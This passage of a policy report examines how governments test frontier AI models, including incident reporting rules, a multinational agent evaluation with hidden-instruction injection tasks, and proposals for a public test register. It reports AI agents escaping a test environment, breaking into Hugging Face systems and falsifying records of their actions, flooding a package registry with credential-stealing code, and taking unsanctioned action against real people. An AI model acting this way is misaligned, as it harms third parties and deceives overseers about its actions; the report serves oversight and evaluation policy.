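Developers fix many of the weaknesses that CAISI and AISI report. This is encouraging, but such advice is easy to follow, because most of the fixes are cheap and the company would be embarrassed if an outsider later found the same flaw. A developer would find it harder to delay a profitable model for three months, and no published case seems to show either body advising this, so it isn't known whether a developer would agree.

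Governments could make the advice harder to ignore by requiring a written reply before release. The developer would have to say what it had changed and why it had rejected any recommendations, and a named executive would have to sign the reply. Obernolte and Trahan could add this requirement to their draft without giving auditors a veto. Under the Accord, the board committees could ask for such a reply now. The reply would have little effect unless it went to someone outside the company.

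### Conditions that a developer can enforce

In weapons reviews, limits on use are often more important than outright rejections. The American cases of 2026 followed the same pattern, and none of the three models was permanently banned. About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 before everyone else. Selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, and Fable 5 was re-released with a stronger classifier.

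Conditions on a release let some people benefit from a model while testers learn more about it. This mattered a great deal for Mythos 5 because the first organisations to regain access were those that run and defend critical infrastructure.

But a condition works only if somebody can enforce it. An army can order its gunners not to fire near a town, while an AI developer has to enforce most conditions through software. Commerce restricted use by nationality, which Anthropic had no means of checking, so a limit on some users became a ban on all of them. Officials could have avoided this by asking the company beforehand which restrictions it could apply. Conditions enforced through software would not work on a model whose weights anyone can download, so testers would have to examine such a model before its release.

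Approving customers one at a time lets officials decide which companies get a better tool than their competitors. Because the framework is unpublished, a company left off the list cannot tell whether the reason was security or politics. A published rule, such as early access for hospitals, banks and power companies, would be less open to favouritism.

### A veto without independent evidence

Weapons reviews suggest that a formal veto achieves little unless the reviewer has independent evidence, and the Fable 5 case seems to support this only in part. The export order had a very large effect, since it took two models away from users around the world. It was far less successful as a safety measure, because the government acted on one company's report about another and the weakness seems to have existed in many older models.

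A quick independent check might have prevented the mistake. CAISI could have tried Amazon's technique on a few models already on the market, as Anthropic says it later did itself. Anthropic and several other companies are now drafting a common scale for judging how serious such bypasses are. Its four criteria are how far the technique takes a user beyond what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily people could discover the technique.

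W. Hays Parks used a similar comparison in 1997, when he judged the combat shotgun against weapons that armies already accepted. In both fields, if reviewers compare each new weapon or model only with the last one they allowed, small increases in danger could add up until they allow something they would have refused at the start. AI testers should therefore compare new models with a fixed earlier model, and replace it only after deciding openly that the added danger is acceptable.

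## What AI testers learn from companies and share with others

In the United States and Britain, most of what government testers learn about an unreleased model is what its developer agrees to tell them. The testers and the developer then decide what to tell the public and other governments. Most of this sharing is voluntary, and laws cover only parts of it.

### What developers have to hand over

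Besides access to the model, testers need background information, such as what data the developer trained it on, which tests the developer has already run and how the safeguards work. This information lets them look for gaps in the developer's tests instead of repeating them.

In the United States, a developer's duties to CAISI come from its agreement with CAISI. NIST describes these agreements as supporting information-sharing, but outsiders know little about their terms. It is unclear whether a developer must hand over its own test results or tell CAISI about later changes to a model, and whether it can request changes to a CAISI report before publication. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In August Khanna asked the department to justify the removal.

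AISI also depends on developers' consent, while the EU AI Office can demand documents. Swedish agencies must report every weapon project to the reviewing delegation, so its members at least know which projects exist. CAISI and AISI cannot be sure they know about every model that a company uses only internally.

### Incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty is narrower than it looks, because legislators wrote the definition for finished AI products and did not adapt it when they added rules on the underlying models. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

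- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents were involved, some 700 took part in the attack, and some falsified the records of what they had done. Under a literal reading of the definition, the Act did not require OpenAI to report the accident, because it caused no physical damage, "property" in the Act appears to mean physical objects, and Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure. OpenAI told the AI Office and the public anyway.

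The European Commission has tried to close this gap. Its guidelines and a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed both count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but neither document binds a court.

A second gap concerns models not on the European market. The main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI thinks the Act probably applied because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July, while the incident was under way. If only internal models had been involved, OpenAI would have had a better argument for staying silent.

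In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The AI Office is therefore known to have received a report on only one of the three incidents. The unclear definition may partly explain this, but a company also has little reason to disclose an incident that nobody else has connected to it.

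California's law, SB 53, has higher thresholds. Three of its four categories of reportable incident require physical harm or very large damage, so a foreign state could steal a model's weights without triggering a report. A report needs only a short description of the incident, and the public sees only aggregated information once a year. Large developers also send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but they choose which assessments to make, so a company can reduce what it discloses by making fewer.

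LawAI proposes that California replace most of these thresholds with a list of observable events, such as the theft of unreleased weights or a model evading its developer's controls, whether or not anyone was hurt. This is a good idea because a company can tell whether weights have been stolen much more easily than whether "catastrophic risk" has increased. For Europe, LawAI suggests copying aviation, where people who report an incident get protection from sanctions. Full protection could let a reckless company escape a penalty by reporting the incident, so it might be better to limit protection to near misses.

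Testers can cause incidents too. AISI has disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The European duty to report incidents falls on developers, so it would not cover an accident at a government institute.

### What CAISI and AISI publish

CAISI has completed dozens of evaluations, but NIST's list of its publications includes only a few on named models. The recent ones all concern Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, two models from Z.ai, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

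According to Gizmodo, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing its reports. Senator Budd's office (2026) raised the reported ban with Cairncross and the White House science adviser in a letter of 26 June. Yet CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3 in July, and later one of a Z.ai model released in mid-August, so either the ban was short or it did not apply to every Chinese model. Khanna complained in August that CAISI refused to publish what it knew about content manipulation by Chinese AI, so the ban may still have covered some findings about Chinese models.

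The published reports contain a lot of information about models from companies that compete with American ones, but very little about American models. Nobody outside the government can tell whether so little was published about the American models because their results were reassuring.

AISI has published more about American models, including its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI tests leading systems before and after deployment but does not name them, and there seems to be no public list of all the models it has tested.

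Developers' system cards fill some of the gaps. A card that lists a weakness found by AISI at least shows that AISI tested the model. But the developer writes the card and decides which findings to include and how to describe them. If a card does not mention a government test, the reader cannot tell whether there was no test, the test found nothing, or the developer left the test out.

The White House's voluntary testing framework is also still partly secret. Officials finished it weeks after rogue agents breached companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. On 1 September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for disclosure of the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

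Within two weeks the government released 132 pages, which Marcus (2026) says revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The government later declined to produce key documents, despite its September agreement with the nonprofit (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

Legion, a business that builds products with AI models, provided a supporting statement in the case. Its representative said that day-to-day decisions depended on whether the government had reviewed a model, whether the developer was taking part and whether officials might suspend the model without notice (court papers published by Protect Democracy, 2026). The government could answer the first two questions without revealing any test results.

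### A joint test by nine institutes

Ten governments and public bodies that test AI belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

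The network has published three joint tests. The third, in July 2025, was the largest, although the United States did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other on cybersecurity.

In Singapore's strand, two AI agents each received 156 tasks in English and in eight other languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. The tools were simulated, so nothing the agents did could affect anyone.

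An agent passed if it refused the malicious request, ignored the hidden instruction, or finished the harmless task safely. Human annotators decided whether it had passed, and two other models judged the same behaviour so that the institutes could see how far to trust automated judges.

| Result | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, Model A (larger, closed weights) | 33% | 57% |
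| Pass rate, Model B (smaller, open weights) | 14% | 35% |
| Judge C disagreed with humans | 15% | 36% |
| Judge D disagreed with humans | 23% | 41% |

A failure counted in these pass rates did not always mean danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task and, in some cases, if it could not use the tools. An agent could also get better results because it was less capable. Model B resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, which the Canadian institute thought was probably because it was worse at following them in Farsi. The institute expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

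The judging models were usually more lenient than the human annotators. When an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, the annotators failed it for partly complying, but some judging models passed it because it had not finished. One task asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judging models classified it as harmless. They disagreed with the annotators most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

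The human annotators also sometimes disagreed about whether it was safe to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, or whether unblocking a website was harmful. More testing would not resolve these disagreements, because they are about what counts as harm.

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two open models hacking challenges and changed one setting at a time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The institutes warned that more capable models might benefit more from a higher limit, and Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. Faults in the test environment also affected the results. One challenge gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

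A mistake in the report shows why other governments need more than a summary. In the detailed results, making the output more random hurt Model E and had little effect on Model F, but the list of key findings reverses the two models. A government that read only the key findings would have chosen the wrong settings for both.

The institutes did not name the models they tested, so readers cannot repeat the test on the same ones. The institutes said they wanted to improve testing methods and that the results were not their main focus. The 14 states at Britain's Weapons Review Forum also concentrated on procedure. The United States did not take part in the test but still shared a method, since the institutes used CAISI's version of one set of challenges. Methods are easier to share than results because sharing them does not embarrass a company or reveal what a government knows.

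Singapore and South Korea followed the exercise with a useful joint test of whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee's accounts (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026)).

### What Britain and the United States share

CAISI and UK AISI have gone further than the network by publishing joint results for a named model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so companies had a few days' warning of what the model could do before attackers could run it on their own computers.

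The testers gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. In AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

This assessment was probably easier to publish than most because the developer was a foreign competitor and its model was already available. The written results name two Chinese models but refer to the leading American ones only as a group. Sharing information about American models has become harder since the White House asked in September for the US government to test them before AISI does.

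CAISI (2026) has said that it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the wider network. Thurnherr (2025) argues that the UK and US AI safety institutes would benefit from sharing some kinds of information with the network, but should withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement. The proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes China and India, neither of which belongs to the testing network. Incident reports may be the easiest part to agree on, because a government can pass on a warning without giving anyone access to a model. EU regulators can already share such information with their American counterparts. LawAI notes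 that OpenAI has called for common global standards.

### When one government can rely on another's test

New Zealand considers foreign weapons reviews but decides for itself, while the Netherlands sometimes accepts another government's conclusion. New Zealand's practice suits AI better because governments can agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether to accept the risk.

A government can use a foreign test result only if it knows how the testers got it. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian institute says evaluators should at least state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and its settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. The settings mattered in the Kimi K3 assessment because CAISI and AISI had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the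 comparison does not show what a member of the public could do with those models.

Language also limits how far one country can rely on another's tests. In the joint test, the same model's pass rate varied with the language, as did the accuracy of the automated judges. Kenya could reasonably use a British measurement of a model's hacking skill, but it would have less reason to trust a British test of whether the model helps with fraud in Kiswahili.

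Kenya may have little choice. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the three joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third test, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three tests. Because Canada is a rich country, poverty cannot be the whole explanation, and Canada may have preferred other work.

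Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the models and having each lead at least one part of the test. That would be expensive for a small institute. A cheaper first step would be to let each participant rerun a sample of the tasks, so it could at least catch errors like the misnamed file.

### Reasons for keeping results secret

Secrecy is easiest to defend for tests of dangerous abilities. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that even reporting on biological tests can draw attention to ways of misusing a model. The forum therefore proposes three tiers of disclosure, depending on the audience.

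AI testers have another reason for secrecy that weapons reviewers lack. If they publish their questions, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, and those models will score well without being safer or more capable in general. The Canadian institute concludes that testers have to keep a large proportion of their questions secret.

AI companies' trade secrets justify less secrecy than the military secrets in weapons reviews. A test report might reveal how a company built a model or that an unannounced model exists, but testers can usually describe what a model did without explaining how it works.

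Candour is harder to judge. As long as testing is voluntary, a company that expects bad publicity may share less or withdraw. But SecureWorld points out that taking part also lets companies signal responsibility and help define what counts as safe AI. Anthropic has continued to work with AISI since AISI published its results on Mythos Preview, so publication does not always drive a developer away.

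### A register, a summary and a full report

Governments could deal with most of these concerns by dividing what they disclose into three tiers. The table shows what each tier would include about Mythos Preview.

| Tier | Who could read it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Everyone | AISI tested this version for hacking ability before release; the dates; whether the safeguards were on |
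| Summary | Everyone | It completed the simulated attack in three of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each and no active defenders |
| Full report | Anthropic, the British government and approved foreign institutes | Records of each attempt, the layout of the simulated network, any ways past the safeguards, and AISI's recommendations |

AISI has already published the equivalent of the first two tiers for GPT-5.6. CAISI has published no summary of its tests of the model, but a public register would at least have confirmed when CAISI tested it and for which dangers.

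The register is the easiest tier to justify. The British ministry repeated mistaken assurances about CHARM3 for years because it did not have to cite a dated record. An entry would contain almost nothing an attacker could use. It could reveal an unannounced product, but testers could delay the entry until the model's release, or for a year if the company never released it. If every entry listed the same fields, with "not tested" where that applied, an entry on biology would not draw attention to a particular model.

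A register would also make some errors easier to catch than they were with CHARM3, when the ministry held all the records. Both the government and the developer know about an AI test, so readers could compare the government's entry with the developer's system card. Readers could also easily see when a company had stopped submitting its models, which would discourage companies from leaving over a critical summary.

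Publishing summaries of test results carries more risk. For hacking, criminals would learn little from a success rate that they could not find out soon after the model's release. For biology, it may be safer to state only whether the model did better than a named earlier one. Developers should be able to correct errors and ask testers to remove secrets, but the testers should decide and should say when they have removed something. The same rule would have to apply to ministers and White House officials. Testers should also publish a summary for every model they test, because a company or government that could choose would publish mainly the flattering ones.

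The full report would stay confidential, but at least one foreign institute should be able to read it. Otherwise no other government could check the summary, and an error like the reversed models in the 2025 joint test might go unnoticed.

The main danger of a register is that people would read an entry as an endorsement. A two-day test with little computing power would get an entry just as a two-month test would. Each entry should therefore give the number of days, the number of attempts and the computing limit, and state that a test is not an endorsement.
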